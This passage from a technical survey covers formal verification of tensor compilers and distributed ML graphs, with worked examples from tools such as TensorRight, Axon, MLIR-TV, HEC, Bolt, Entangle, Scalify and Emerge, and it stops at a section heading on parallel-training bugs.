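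The paper gives the general rule without a precondition, but the rule needs one for the same reason the padding rule does. If the first operator removes an element and the convolution then adds a zero, merging the two steps restores the removed element. The version the solver proved presumably excludes negative padding.

### Axon: proving rewrites during a search

*Axon* (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to find new rewrites. Axon generates kernels for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. It tries swapping an operator with the one that follows and uses an SMT solver to check whether the result is the same. If so, Axon keeps both versions and tries to move the operator further. Each accepted swap preserves the function over real arithmetic.

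One such swap involves RMSNorm, a step in many language models that multiplies each row $i$ of a matrix $X$ by a factor $r_i$, roughly one over the root mean square of the row. A multiplication by a weight matrix $W$ often follows. Axon found that the scaling can come last:

$$\sum_k (X_{ik}\, r_i)\, W_{kj} = r_i \sum_k X_{ik} W_{kj}.$$

The chip can then compute $r_i$ and the matrix product in parallel. With this and its other optimisations, Axon's kernel ran up to 1.47 times as fast as the kernel from Amazon's compiler, and about 1.11 times as fast on average.

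The number of terms in these sums is a variable, so the solver cannot expand them, and SMT solvers are poor at finding proofs by induction. Axon therefore gives the solver distributivity as an axiom, which lets it move a factor that does not depend on $k$ outside a sum over $k$. A user of a proof assistant could prove this rule by induction, as with the scaled attention score, but Axon's solver assumes it. If an axiom were wrong, Axon could accept incorrect swaps.

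Axon has little information about functions such as the exponential and the sigmoid $\sigma$, so it rejects swaps that depend on their particular properties. Some of these swaps are valid, and the only loss from rejecting them is speed. Others are wrong, such as swapping SiLU, which computes $x\,\sigma(x)$, with a multiplication by 2. For $x = 1$, applying SiLU first gives 1.46, and multiplying first gives 1.76.

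Axon's proofs cover every size but only one rank at a time. That is enough for a search, because the input program fixes the rank of each tensor. The solver also checks Axon's choice of chip instructions. For example, Trainium's matrix instruction computes $A^\top B$, so Axon has to transpose the first input beforehand. These proofs rely on compiler developers' handwritten descriptions of the instructions. The solver does not check how Axon divides tensors into tiles or writes out the final code. To catch errors in those steps, Axon runs the compiled kernels on random inputs and compares the results with a reference.

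### A proved rule is not a proved compiler pass

Both tools work with exact numbers. The padding rule only moves values and inserts zeros, so it also holds bit for bit in floating point, but moving $r_i$ out of the sum changes the rounding. Kothari and colleagues tried the solver's floating-point theory on this swap, and it took 248 seconds instead of 0.15. They use real arithmetic and rely on the random tests to check rounding error. Those tests allow an absolute error of 0.0001 plus a relative error of 0.0001.

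Integers cause a similar problem. The rule $(2x)/2 \Rightarrow x$ is correct for unbounded integers, but in signed 8-bit arithmetic, doubling 100 overflows to $-56$, and halving that gives $-28$ instead of 100.

A proof also depends on how the operators are defined. Arora and colleagues wrote their own definitions, which sometimes differ from XLA's. In TensorRight, a dynamic slice that runs past the end of a tensor is invalid, so the theorem about replacing it does not apply. XLA instead moves the start back until the slice fits. For a tensor of five elements, numbered from 0, a slice of length 3 that starts at position 4 copies positions 2 to 4. A compiler that kept the original start would produce a slice covering positions 4 to 6, but positions 5 and 6 do not exist.

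XLA runs C++ code, whereas TensorRight proved versions of the rules that the researchers rewrote by hand in its language. If the C++ code that merges two paddings did not check for a negative $l_1$, the theorem would still be true, but XLA would turn $(0, b, c)$ into $(a, b, c)$. *Prism* (2026), which describes another optimiser that checks rewrites against axioms, similarly says that soundness depends on the whole pipeline, including the constraints it imposes when building graphs. Even correct rules, correctly applied, can make a pass run forever, for example if one rule expands $x(y+z)$ into $xy + xz$ and another reverses it.

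Proving the pass itself correct requires verifying the code that matches subgraphs, checks preconditions and edits the graph. Translation validation, the alternative, leaves that code unproved.

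## Checking a single compiler run with a logic solver

An SMT solver can check a compiler pass the same way it compared the two versions of the scaled attention score. The validator turns the program before and after the pass into two formulas, and the solver searches for an input that makes their outputs differ.

A bug in XLA can illustrate the formulas. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, describe a pass for Google's TPUs that speeds up writing a value $v$ to position $i$ of a tensor $x$. The new program numbers all the positions, compares each number with $i$, and writes $v$ wherever they match. However, the pass gave these numbers the same type as $i$. If $i$ was an 8-bit integer, the numbering repeated every 256 positions. For $i$ from 0 to 127, the output at position $p$ was:

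- before the pass: $v$ if $p = i$, otherwise $x[p]$
- after the pass: $v$ if $p \bmod 256 = i$, otherwise $x[p]$

For a tensor with 300 elements, a solver would search for values of $i$, $p$, $v$ and $x$ that make these outputs differ. It could return $i = 5$ and $p = 261$, because the new program overwrites element 261 as well as element 5. Only the indices 0 to 43 trigger the bug in this tensor, so a test with $i = 100$ passes. The fix stores the numbers in 32 bits. Both conditions then become $p = i$, and the solver finds no difference. Cano and colleagues found this bug with AI agents that write tests, but a validator would have needed only the two programs.

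### MLIR-TV and its encoding of tensors

MLIR-TV (2022) was the first SMT-based validator for MLIR, a framework that TensorFlow and other projects use to build compilers. An MLIR program combines "dialects", small languages for tensors, memory buffers, loops and so on. Later tools can check programs that MLIR-TV cannot, but building them involves the same choices about what information to give the solver.

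MLIR-TV represents a tensor as a function from positions to elements, with the rows stored one after another. For example, transposing an $N \times N$ matrix $t$ gives a tensor whose element at position $i$ is

$$t\big[(i \bmod N)\cdot N + \lfloor i/N \rfloor\big].$$

For a 2 × 2 matrix stored as $(a, b, c, d)$, the formula reads positions 0, 2, 1 and 3, which gives $(a, c, b, d)$.

MLIR's tensor loops specify which elements each iteration reads and which iterations are independent. If a loop adds $A$ to the transpose of $B$, MLIR-TV can encode the result directly as $C[i][j] = A[i][j] + B[j][i]$, without searching for an invariant. A counterexample needs only one wrong element, so when every operator works element by element, MLIR-TV compares the programs at a single arbitrary position, whatever the tensor's size.

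Floating-point arithmetic is harder. Solvers can model it exactly by replacing each operation with a circuit of Boolean gates (bit-blasting), but the circuits are large. Many passes don't depend on exact arithmetic. For example, how the chip rounds doesn't affect whether a pass copies a tensor into the right memory buffer. MLIR-TV therefore treats addition as an unknown function and represents each number by a short label. It needs only enough labels for one counterexample. If a pass replaces $a + b$ with $b + a$, the two programs contain at most four different numbers ($a$, $b$ and the two results), so two-bit labels are enough.

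If addition were encoded as an arbitrary function, the solver could choose one for which $a + b$ and $b + a$ differ, and would reject a harmless swap of the operands. MLIR-TV prevents this by defining $a + b$ as $g(a, b) \mathbin{\&} g(b, a)$, where $g$ is an unknown function and $\&$ is the bitwise "and". Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the result. The definition still allows every commutative function, because if $g$ is already commutative, the formula returns $g(a, b)$. On 57 handwritten pairs of programs, MLIR-TV's abstract encoding was on average 13.6 times as fast as exact floating-point arithmetic.

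Sums need another trick, since the standard solver language has no operator that adds up an array. MLIR-TV makes "sum" an unknown function too, but compilers often reorder sums for speed, and the solver should accept this. For each pair of sums, MLIR-TV introduces an unknown function $f$ from elements to integers and adds the condition

$$\text{sum}(A) \ne \text{sum}(A') \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_{x \in A} f(x) \ne \sum_{x \in A'} f(x).$$

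If $A'$ contains the same elements as $A$ in a different order, the totals on the right are equal for every $f$, so the two sums must be equal. If $A = [a, b]$ and $A' = [a, c]$ with $b \ne c$, the solver can choose $f(b) = 1$ and $f = 0$ for everything else. The totals then differ, so the solver can make the sums differ too. The method requires arrays of fixed length and ignores the rounding error that reordering can cause.

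### False alarms, timeouts and real bugs

Unknown functions are sound but can cause false alarms, because a counterexample may depend on an "addition" that no computer performs. When a check fails or times out, MLIR-TV tries again with more detail. In the first round, it treats a dot product as an unknown function unrelated to sums. In the second, it treats it as a sum of products. In the third, it also expands short sums, which lets it confirm that $\text{sum}([1.0, 2.0])$ equals $1.0 + 2.0$. It still cannot generally confirm that a compiler may replace such an addition with its result, 3.0. For that, the user has to switch to exact floating-point arithmetic, which does not allow additions to be reordered freely.

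On MLIR's own unit tests, MLIR-TV validated 433 cases, reached its 30-second limit on 8 and failed on 8. The researchers limited variable tensor sizes to 100, so they may have missed bugs that appear only in larger tensors. They found several real errors that involved special values. For example, MLIR simplified $x + 0.0$ to $x$, which is wrong when $x$ is the floating-point value $-0.0$, because $-0.0 + 0.0$ is $+0.0$. MLIR's developers fixed this rule. As with Alive2, some disagreements came from vague documentation, for example about when a buffer becomes read-only after a program clones it.

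The researchers also compiled three small networks, a text classifier and the image networks SqueezeNet and MobileNet. They split the programs into functions of about ten instructions and checked seven passes. MLIR-TV validated all seven for the text classifier. For the image networks, validation of the last two passes failed because they used operations that MLIR-TV did not support, so these failures are not evidence of a compiler bug. Production graphs are much larger than these functions. In a sample of about 200,000 graphs from Google's TPUs, Cano and colleagues found that more than 40% had over 10,000 nodes, even when each fused kernel counted as one node.

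Unknown functions have an advantage over real arithmetic when rounding matters. Cano and colleagues describe a program that rounds $x$ to 16 bits, converts it back to 32 bits and subtracts the result from $x$ to obtain the rounding error. The compiled code skipped both conversions and computed $x - x = 0$. In real arithmetic the conversions do nothing, so the original program also returns 0 and a checker using real arithmetic would approve the faulty code. An encoding that treats rounding as an unknown function doesn't assume that it returns $x$, so it would reject the change. But a validator can only find this bug if it checks low-level code generation, because the conversions were still present in the optimised graph and disappeared at that later stage. Low-level code generation accounted for 43% of the bugs that Google's automated testing campaigns found and fixed, compared with 25% for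 high-level simplifications.

### Loops with explicit counters

In MLIR's lower-level dialects, loops have explicit counters and write to memory. Yin, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *HEC* that MLIR-TV does not support the "affine" dialect, where many loop optimisations take place. Their tool, HEC, puts both programs into an e-graph and uses the SMT solver Z3 only for side conditions. It has 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and logic. Loop unrolling, which copies the loop body so that each iteration does more work, doesn't fit a fixed rule because the number of copies and the loop bounds vary. HEC instead searches for loops that match a pattern and generates a rule for those loops.

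Suppose a loop runs from 0 to 100 inclusive and the compiler unrolls it by a factor of two. The new program has a loop of 50 iterations with two copies of the body, followed by a loop that handles the last element. HEC compares the bodies, and Z3 checks that the total number of iterations is unchanged ($50 \times 2 + 1 = 101$). HEC then adds a rule that merges the two new loops into the original one. If the compiler has unrolled a loop twice, HEC repeats the process.

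Yin and colleagues used HEC to find two errors in MLIR's optimiser. One was in loop fusion. In the original program, the first loop copies each element's left neighbour into it, and the second adds 1 to every element except the first. Starting from $(7, 0, 0)$, this gives $(7, 7, 7)$ and then $(7, 8, 8)$. The optimiser fused the loops, so the program increments each element before copying it to the next position and returns $(7, 8, 9)$. The other error was in loop unrolling and occurred when a loop's start lay beyond its end. For example, a loop from $n + 10$ to $2n$ should not run at all for $n = 5$, but the unrolled version ran once.

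HEC can wrongly report "not equivalent" when a rule is missing, and it doesn't give an input on which the programs differ. An "equivalent" verdict depends on the loop patterns, which Yin and colleagues assume are correct. Z3 checks only whether a program meets a pattern's conditions.

Most of the checks took less than a minute. The largest test of arithmetic rewrites had 108,012 lines of code and took 38 minutes. Nested unrolling took longer to check because it multiplies the amount of code. For a matrix product, unrolling by 64 took 17 seconds, but unrolling by 16 and then by 8 took 102 seconds.

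### Replacing a layer with hardware commands

A compiler for an AI accelerator may replace a whole layer with a few commands that configure the chip and start it, so the layer's loops are not visible in the compiled program. Gaonkar and colleagues check this step with Bolt, a tool that uses a formal model of the hardware to determine what the commands do. For a linear layer on FlexASR, a speech-recognition accelerator, the model contains 28 loops, nested up to seven deep.

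Bolt's method has three steps. First, the user rewrites the reference program until its loops match those of the hardware. For the linear layer, this took 29 rewrites, such as splitting one loop over all inputs into a loop over blocks and another within each block. Second, the user states where the hardware stores each tensor element. Third, Bolt combines the two programs into a "product program" that runs matching iterations together, and Z3 checks the result.

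Running them together simplifies the proof. Let $s$ be the reference's running total and $h$ the hardware's. In each iteration, the programs compute

$$s' = s + w\,x, \qquad h' = h + w_h\,x_h,$$

where $w_h$ and $x_h$ are the weight and input that the hardware reads from its own buffers. If $s = h$ before the iteration, and the buffers hold the right values, then $s' = h'$ afterwards. The solver can check this step once instead of unrolling the loop. It also checks the user's claims about the buffers, so a wrong claim makes the proof fail. A wrong rewrite rule is more dangerous, since Bolt relies on the rules being correct.

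FlexASR uses its own number format, which Bolt treats as a set of unknown functions. The user inserts the same functions into the reference program during the first step. The proof therefore shows that the chip applies the right operations to the right elements, but not that its number format is accurate enough.

Validators need less help from users if the compiler records what it did. *Automated Translation Validation of a Compiler* (Melchert, 2025) uses the compiler's scheduling information to compare successive stages automatically, from application code to hardware design. In *Translation Validation of Tensor Programming Languages* (Clément, 2022), the compiler for Halide, a tensor programming language, annotates each array assignment with the part of the specification it implements. The method was able to check complete Halide benchmarks. Bolt doesn't use such records, so it also works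 when the compiler is unavailable or an independent party does the checking.

Gaonkar and colleagues tried six mappings with a limit of six hours per check. These were the results:

| Operation | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of pooling | Real hardware | 5 to 7 minutes each |
| Linear layer | 16 × 16 weights | 7 minutes |
| Linear layer | 32 × 32 weights | 5.1 hours |
| Linear layer | 64 × 64 weights, real hardware | Timeout |
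| Convolution | Smallest | 7 minutes |
| Convolution | Intermediate | Timeout |
| Convolution added to earlier results | Smallest | 4 seconds |
| Convolution added to earlier results | Intermediate | 2.2 hours |
| Convolution added to earlier results | Real hardware | 5.7 hours |

The two kinds of convolution have the same 12 loops, but the second was about 100 times as fast to check at the smallest size. Its running totals match on both sides throughout, so the proof needs half as many invariants about where data is stored.

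### Kernels written by language models

Solvers can also check kernels that were not compiled from the reference program. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes a tool that compares a PyTorch program with an optimised PyTorch or Triton version, such as one written by a language model. The tool extracts the FX graph, expands any Triton code and breaks the operators into simpler ones. It then writes these as formulas on individual numbers and passes the formulas to Z3. On the first level of KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, the tool proved 16 optimised kernels equivalent to their references. It also confirmed two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests.

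One bug was a constant that the kernel had truncated to 32-bit precision. The error was about 100 times smaller than a typical test tolerance, but a solver can still detect it. For example, if the reference multiplies by 0.1 and the kernel multiplies by the nearest 32-bit number, about 0.1000000015, then any nonzero input is a counterexample over the real numbers. A user who only needs equality within the usual tolerance might not call this a bug.

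The tool is at an early stage and handles only straight-line kernels without loops. It also checks Triton code rather than the PTX produced from it, so it would miss errors that the Triton compiler introduces.

### Why checks become slow, and what a timeout means

Writing a formula for every output element produces very large formulas as matrices grow. The product of two $n \times n$ matrices has $n^2$ elements, each with $n$ multiplications, so there are 8 multiplications for $n = 2$ and 134 million for $n = 512$. Modeling floating-point arithmetic exactly makes the formulas larger still, because each 32-bit multiplication has to multiply two 24-bit numbers. A simple circuit for this forms $24 \times 24 = 576$ one-bit products before it adds and rounds them.

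Unrolling nested loops multiplies their iteration counts, so eight nested loops with four iterations each produce $4^8 = 65{,}536$ copies of the innermost body. Gaonkar and colleagues tried a standard method based on unrolling, and it failed even on their smallest cases. They also gave the smallest pooling problem to a solver that searches for invariants automatically. It had not finished after a day, whereas Bolt took one second with invariants supplied by the user.

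Invariants don't remove the dependence on size entirely. Claims about many elements at once, such as "every element of this buffer equals the corresponding tensor element", are often hard for solvers to handle, so Bolt replaces some of them with a separate equation for each element. This probably contributes to the steep growth for the linear layer, where the 32 × 32 case had eight times as many multiplications as the 16 × 16 case but took 43 times as long.

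Leaving the sizes as variables, as TensorRight does for rules proved ahead of time, can also make the address formulas nonlinear. If a program divides a tensor into blocks of $k$ elements, element $c$ of block $b$ has the address $bk + c$. With $k = 16$, this is $16b + c$, a linear formula that solvers can usually handle. If $k$ is also unknown, the address contains a product of two variables, and no algorithm can decide every question about such integer formulas. Bolt avoids this by fixing all sizes before it calls the solver, so a proof for 32 × 32 weights doesn't cover the 64 × 64 weights on the real chip. Some validators for distributed models shrink the tensors to save solver time, which requires a separate argument that the result carries over to the full size.

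A timeout means only that the solver found neither a proof nor a counterexample within the limit. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Alive2 on 30 LLVM optimisations that they knew to be correct, all without loops and with fixed number sizes. Alive2 validated 20 and timed out on the other 10. A language model then wrote proofs for all ten in the proof assistant Lean, which checked them. Because the test included only correct optimisations, it doesn't measure how often an optimisation that times out is incorrect.

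When the solver times out, developers can split the program into smaller parts, supply more invariants or try a different encoding. The compiler can also discard the pass's output and use the earlier program, which gives up any speedup but keeps unproved code out of the result.

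## Matching two graphs by rewriting them

Two graphs of the same network often differ only in how they arrange whole operators. A checker can then treat each tensor as a single symbol, without a formula for every number in it, and use rewrite rules to show that the two outputs are equal. The amount of computation hardly depends on tensor size, so this method can handle much larger models than a solver that works on individual elements.

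### Equality saturation on a small pair of graphs

Consider a reference graph that multiplies two matrices and applies ReLU, and a deployed graph that splits the product across two devices:

- reference: $C = AB$, then $Y = \text{ReLU}(C)$
- deployed: $P_1 = A_1B_1$ and $P_2 = A_2B_2$, then $S = P_1 + P_2$, then $Z = \text{ReLU}(S)$

The checker puts all these nodes into one e-graph, each in a group of its own. According to the input map, $A$ consists of $A_1$ and $A_2$ side by side, and $B$ consists of $B_1$ on top of $B_2$. The checker adds nodes for these joined matrices and merges them with $A$ and $B$. Then it applies the rule

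$$[X_1\;\;X_2]\begin{bmatrix}W_1\\W_2\end{bmatrix} = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2.$$

This rule matches the node $AB$, even though $AB$ doesn't look like the rule's left side, because $A$ is now in the same group as $[A_1\;\;A_2]$ and $B$ is in the same group as the stacked matrix. The rule's right side is $A_1B_1 + A_2B_2$, which the e-graph already contains as $S$, so the checker merges $C$ and $S$.

The last step needs no rule. $Y$ and $Z$ apply the same operator to inputs in the same group, so they must be equal, and the e-graph merges them by a property called congruence. If another hundred identical operators followed in both graphs, congruence would merge all of them too. The number of rules a checker needs therefore depends on how the graphs differ, not on how long they are. If the deployed graph left out the addition, $P_1$ would never join the group of $C$, and the outputs would stay in separate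 groups.

The checker repeats these rounds until no rule adds anything new, which is called saturation. If the outputs are still in different groups then, no sequence of these rewrites leads from one to the other. Some rules produce so many expressions that the checker has to stop before saturation. For example, a rule that cuts a block of 1,000 rows in two can do so in 999 places and then cut each piece again.

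*Equality Saturation* (Tate, Stepp and colleagues, 2010) presents the method as a way to optimise Java programs and also uses it to check another optimiser, Soot. The tool validated 98% of Soot's runs, and the other 2% included a real bug. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast e-graph library that later checkers build on. A single merge can set off many others through congruence, and earlier e-graphs carried these out immediately. The egg library makes all the merges of a round first and then updates the nodes they affect. It derived a set of TASO's rewrite rules from TASO's axioms in 1.56 seconds, compared with 24.65 seconds for the SMT solver Z3.

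### Entangle: one operator at a time

Many plans, unlike the one in the example, don't leave every device with the complete output. Wang and colleagues use a reference that computes $C = AB$ and $F = C - E$. In their deployed graph, the devices compute the partial products $C_1$ and $C_2$. A communication step called reduce-scatter adds them but gives each device only half the rows of the sum, $D_1$ or $D_2$. Each device then subtracts its half of $E$ and returns $F_1$ or $F_2$. Stacking $F_1$ on $F_2$ gives $F$, but no single tensor in the deployed graph equals $F$.

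Their tool, Entangle, searches for such "clean relations", which may only rearrange or combine the devices' tensors. Entangle looks for one for every tensor in the reference graph, not just for the final output. It goes through the reference's operators in order and takes four steps for each:

1. It writes the operator's output in terms of deployed tensors, using the relations it has already found for the inputs. For the product, this gives $[A_1\;\;A_2]$ times $B_1$ stacked on $B_2$.
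2. It applies rewrite rules, which the paper calls lemmas, in an e-graph. One result is $A_1B_1 + A_2B_2$.
3. It replaces parts of these expressions with deployed tensors that compute them, which gives $C_1 + C_2$ and also $D_1$ stacked on $D_2$.
4. It keeps only the clean relations.

For the subtraction, Entangle takes $D_1$ stacked on $D_2$, subtracts $E_1$ stacked on $E_2$, and gets $F_1$ stacked on $F_2$. If it finds no clean relation for an operator, it stops and reports that operator.

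Each e-graph covers one reference operator and the deployed tensors related to it, so it stays small. Entangle also limits lemmas that could produce endless variants. For example, it splits a tensor in two only if the pieces already occur in the graph.

Wang and colleagues call the tool sound because every approval comes with such a relation, but the relation is only as reliable as the lemmas. The researchers took some lemmas from TASO and a related optimiser, and wrote others from mathematical definitions and PyTorch's documentation. The code checks that shapes and types fit, which is weaker than a proof. Such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, one simplified lemma printed in the paper swaps two dimensions. When two matrices are stacked vertically, it replaces "keep some columns of the stack" with "keep some rows of each matrix and put them side by side". This is probably a slip in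 the printed version, and a shape check would catch it. A tool such as TensorRight could prove some of these lemmas for tensors of every size.

Entangle is incomplete. It assumes that both graphs have had the same optimisations and perform their operations in the same order. Suppose the reference computes attention step by step, but the deployed graph uses a fused kernel that never outputs the score matrix. Entangle then has nothing to match with the reference's score matrix and reports a bug, even if the kernel is correct. To avoid such false alarms, the researchers generate both graphs with the same settings and change only the number of devices. The reference is then an optimised single-device program rather than the original formula, so Entangle can't detect an optimisation error that both graphs share.

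The checks took between 10 and 245 seconds. In the main comparison, which covered one layer split across two devices, every model took less than two minutes. The researchers also tested GPT and Llama-3 with up to eight layers and eight devices. The time grew in proportion to the number of layers but faster than the number of devices, because every device adds its own tensors to the graph. Wang and colleagues argue that checking one layer is enough because all layers contain the same operators. They also found that two devices were enough to expose most bugs, so it makes sense to run that smaller check first, although it doesn't prove that a plan for eight devices is correct.

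They tested Entangle on nine real bugs, five of them from ByteDance. One of those five, the wrongly split expert weights described earlier, was new. Another involved the table of sines and cosines that many language models use to encode a token's position. If two devices share a text of 2,048 tokens, the second device should use the second half of the table. It did so when computing the output, but it used the first half when computing gradients. In a third, the developers forgot to divide a term of the training loss by the number of devices, so the term was too large by that factor. The remaining two were a mismatch between adding and removing padding, and a missing sum over devices.

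An open-source bug in the list shows why numerical comparison can mislead. Hugging Face's training code could process a batch in several pieces, but it didn't scale the loss to account for this. The bug was first reported in 2021, but it was misdiagnosed as numerical error and wasn't fixed until 2024.

Three of the nine bugs were missing additions that a clean relation could still supply, as in the earlier matrix example. Entangle found them only after the user stated the expected output map. It appends that map to the graphs and checks whether the results are equal.

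### Scalify: facts about tensors instead of copies for each device

Scalify, the tool presented in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), avoids the growth with the number of devices. It checks graphs from two of Amazon's frameworks for its Trainium chips. All devices run the same program, so the deployed graph contains one copy of it, and Scalify records how each tensor relates to the reference. A tensor is "sharded" if each device holds a slice, "partial" if the devices' values still have to be added, and "duplicate" if every device holds the full tensor.

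Rules derive new facts from old ones. If both inputs of a matrix product are sharded along the inner dimension, the result is labeled "partial". A communication step that adds the values over all devices removes this label. If a developer forgets this step, the next addition might combine a partial tensor with a complete one. No rule covers that case, so the derivation stops.

The facts about the inputs come from the compiler, which the researchers modified to log how it splits each tensor. They added facts about some auxiliary tensors, such as device numbers, by hand. Scalify assumes all these facts are correct.

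Layout changes need a separate method, because many sequences of reshapes and transposes produce the right shape but the wrong order. A bug in one of Amazon's frameworks is of this kind. Suppose a program processes two texts, $a$ and $b$, with three tokens each, and stores the results in the order

$$a_1,\; b_1,\; a_2,\; b_2,\; a_3,\; b_3.$$

The next step needs one row per text. The faulty code reshapes the list into two rows of three, which gives $(a_1, b_1, a_2)$ and $(b_2, a_3, b_3)$ and mixes the texts. The corrected code reshapes the list into three rows of two and then transposes the result, which gives $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ and $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$. Both versions produce an output of shape 2 × 3.

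Scalify distinguishes them by tracking axes instead of elements. It labels the stored list "token, then text", because the text changes fastest, and compares this order with the reference's. If the orders differ, it works out which reshapes and transposes would convert one into the other and checks whether the deployed graph performs them. This works for reshapes that merge whole axes or split them again, which is how many production frameworks use reshape, according to Zulkifli and colleagues.

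To keep the e-graphs small, Scalify divides the model into layers and each layer into stages. Without this division, it ran out of resources even on the smallest Llama model. Scalify passes the facts about each layer's output to the next layer. If a later layer has the same structure as one already checked, Scalify reuses the earlier result. Reuse is safe only if the comparison between layers includes everything the result depends on, such as how the layer's inputs are split.

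The researchers ran it on a computer with six processor cores and 16 GB of memory, using plans for 32 Trainium cores:

| Model | Layers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 1 minute 52 seconds |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 56 | 3 minutes 1 second |

The time grew linearly with the number of layers and didn't depend on the length of the text, the batch size or the number of cores. By comparison, Zulkifli and colleagues say that TrainVerify, the solver-based tool of Lu and colleagues, takes days for the largest Llama model. Zulkifli and colleagues' results cover only inference graphs, but they see no obstacle in principle to checking training.

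Scalify often marks many nodes as unverified, because one error prevents it from deriving facts about everything that follows. It therefore reports only the unverified nodes whose inputs are all verified, along with the file and line that produced them. It detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the researchers recreated in one of Amazon's frameworks. The other two, which involved slicing the cache and arranging the final scores, arose in code that the graph doesn't cover. When an operation was missing, Scalify could identify the function that needed it but not the operation itself. It also found five new bugs in the two frameworks, including wrong layouts, wrong splitting and an inconsistency in numerical precision.

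### Emerge: finding the rules by running both programs

Entangle and Scalify compare graphs from the same framework. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares independent implementations of the same model, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and one from vLLM, a system for serving language models quickly. These graphs differ in so many ways that writing all the rewrite rules in advance is impractical, so the paper's tool, Emerge, generates them as needed.

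Emerge runs both implementations on the same input and stores the resulting tensor with each group in the e-graph. If the tensors of two groups match within a tolerance, 0.01 by default, Emerge treats the groups as possibly equal. It also tries transposing, reshaping, joining and splitting tensors to make them match.

In GPT-2, for example, the Hugging Face version computes a layer with the operator addmm, and vLLM uses the operator linear, which expects the weights in transposed form. Emerge first compares the loaded weights and finds that one matrix is the transpose of the other. After the layers run, it finds that their outputs match too. It then traces both operators back to a set of tensors that they share and replaces these with variables. The result is a general rule:

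$$\text{linear}(a,\, c^\top,\, b) = \text{addmm}(b,\, a,\, c).$$

Emerge stops tracing as early as possible. If it continued past the normalisation step that produced $a$, the rule would apply only to layers that follow such a step.

Matching values only suggest a rule, so Emerge validates it before using it. For scalar arithmetic and operators that only rearrange elements, it tries to prove the rule with Z3. In GPT-2, one implementation splits a tensor into pieces of width 512, and the other splits it into three equal pieces. Z3 proved that these agree if the total width is $3 \times 512$. For fused kernels and operators such as softmax, Emerge instead runs both sides on random inputs that satisfy the rule's conditions. Once a rule is validated, Emerge merges the two groups, and by congruence, applying the same operation to equal inputs gives equal results. Emerge can reuse the rule in later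 layers.

Zhan and colleagues tested five model families. All the correct pairs passed, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. Each model needed only 14 to 21 rules.

Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and identified the exact operator in six of them. TTrace, which compares intermediate tensors numerically, detected seven. Emerge missed two bugs because they were in branches that the test inputs didn't trigger, and a third because it arose while loading weights, before the captured graph begins.

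Emerge found eight new bugs in current releases, all of which developers have confirmed. In several cases, the faster implementation ignored a setting. For example, some attention kernels for GPT-2 ignored an option for scaling attention scores, a bug that appears only if somebody changes the default.

### Why a tested rule is not a proof

The evidence for the five correct pairs is weaker than the "full functional equivalence" claimed in the paper. Emerge used 86 rules across the five models, counting a rule again for each model that needed it. Z3 proved 64 of these, and the other 22 only passed random tests. The tested rules include the most important ones, such as those for attention kernels. Even the rule for addmm and linear was only tested, although it is simple algebra.

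The first Qwen model scales attention differently once a text exceeds a certain length. vLLM left this out, which was one of the new bugs Emerge caught. If all of Emerge's inputs had been short, the two attention kernels would have agreed on every test, and Emerge would have accepted a false rule that they are equal. Congruence would then have merged everything after them through steps that were valid given that rule, and Emerge would have reported that the models were equivalent for texts of any length.

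More tests help only if they include inputs that trigger the bug. If a kernel is wrong on one random input in 10,000, it passes 1,000 independent random tests with probability $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. If the sampling method never produces long texts, no number of tests will reveal a bug that occurs only on long texts.

The relations between weights also depend on numerical comparison. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, two unrelated vectors match if every entry in both has an absolute value below 0.005. The tolerance is adjustable. The relation applies only to the weights that Emerge loaded, so it is not a proof for all weights.

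Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that tested rules may be unsound, though they saw none lead to a wrong result. Emerge labels each rule as proved or tested and gives users the list, so they can see which rules still need a proof. An equivalence verdict holds for all inputs over real arithmetic only if every rule used to reach it does too and the captured graphs include every branch that can run.

### Telling a bug from a missing rule

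As with HEC, if the two outputs fail to merge, the cause may be a bug or a missing rule, and adding more rules may never remove this ambiguity. *Prism* also uses an e-graph in its checker, with axioms for a narrower class of tensor programs. It leaves open whether a complete set of axioms exists even for that class.

With Entangle, the first mismatch on a new model may well come from a missing lemma. The four language models in the main comparison needed between 2 and 17 new lemmas each, mostly because they used specialised operators. Once these were in place, Wang and colleagues saw no false alarms. A mismatch is therefore much stronger evidence of a bug if a similar plan for the same model has already passed and both graphs were produced with the same settings.

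Scalify can also raise false alarms because it divides the graph and can miss an equality that depends on operators in different parts. It needs new rules for some ways of distributing a model, such as giving each device different layers. Zulkifli and colleagues don't report how often correct graphs fail the check, so their results don't show how likely a mismatch is to be a bug.

Emerge can often distinguish a real mismatch from a failure to find a rule, because it stores the operators' values. If two operators receive matching inputs but return clearly different outputs, no correct rule can connect them, and the test input is a counterexample. If the outputs match but Emerge finds no valid rule, its search may have missed one. Users of Entangle and Scalify could make the same comparison by running both graphs up to the reported operator.

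Small numerical differences remain ambiguous. In one of the known bugs, one implementation of Gemma used the exact GELU activation function and the other used an approximation. The two versions differ by less than 0.001, well within the tolerance of 0.01 that Emerge uses to propose matches. Emerge still traced the bug to the right operator, which comparing values at that tolerance could not have done.

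## Verifying distributed plans for models of hundreds of billions of parameters

TrainVerify, a tool by Lu and colleagues, checks training plans for thousands of GPUs with a solver that works on individual tensor elements. To make this feasible, it splits the two graphs into short stages and replaces large tensors with small ones within each stage. Using smaller tensors is safe only if equivalence for small tensors implies equivalence for large ones, so the result of the check depends on the proof of that claim.

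### Bugs in parallel training

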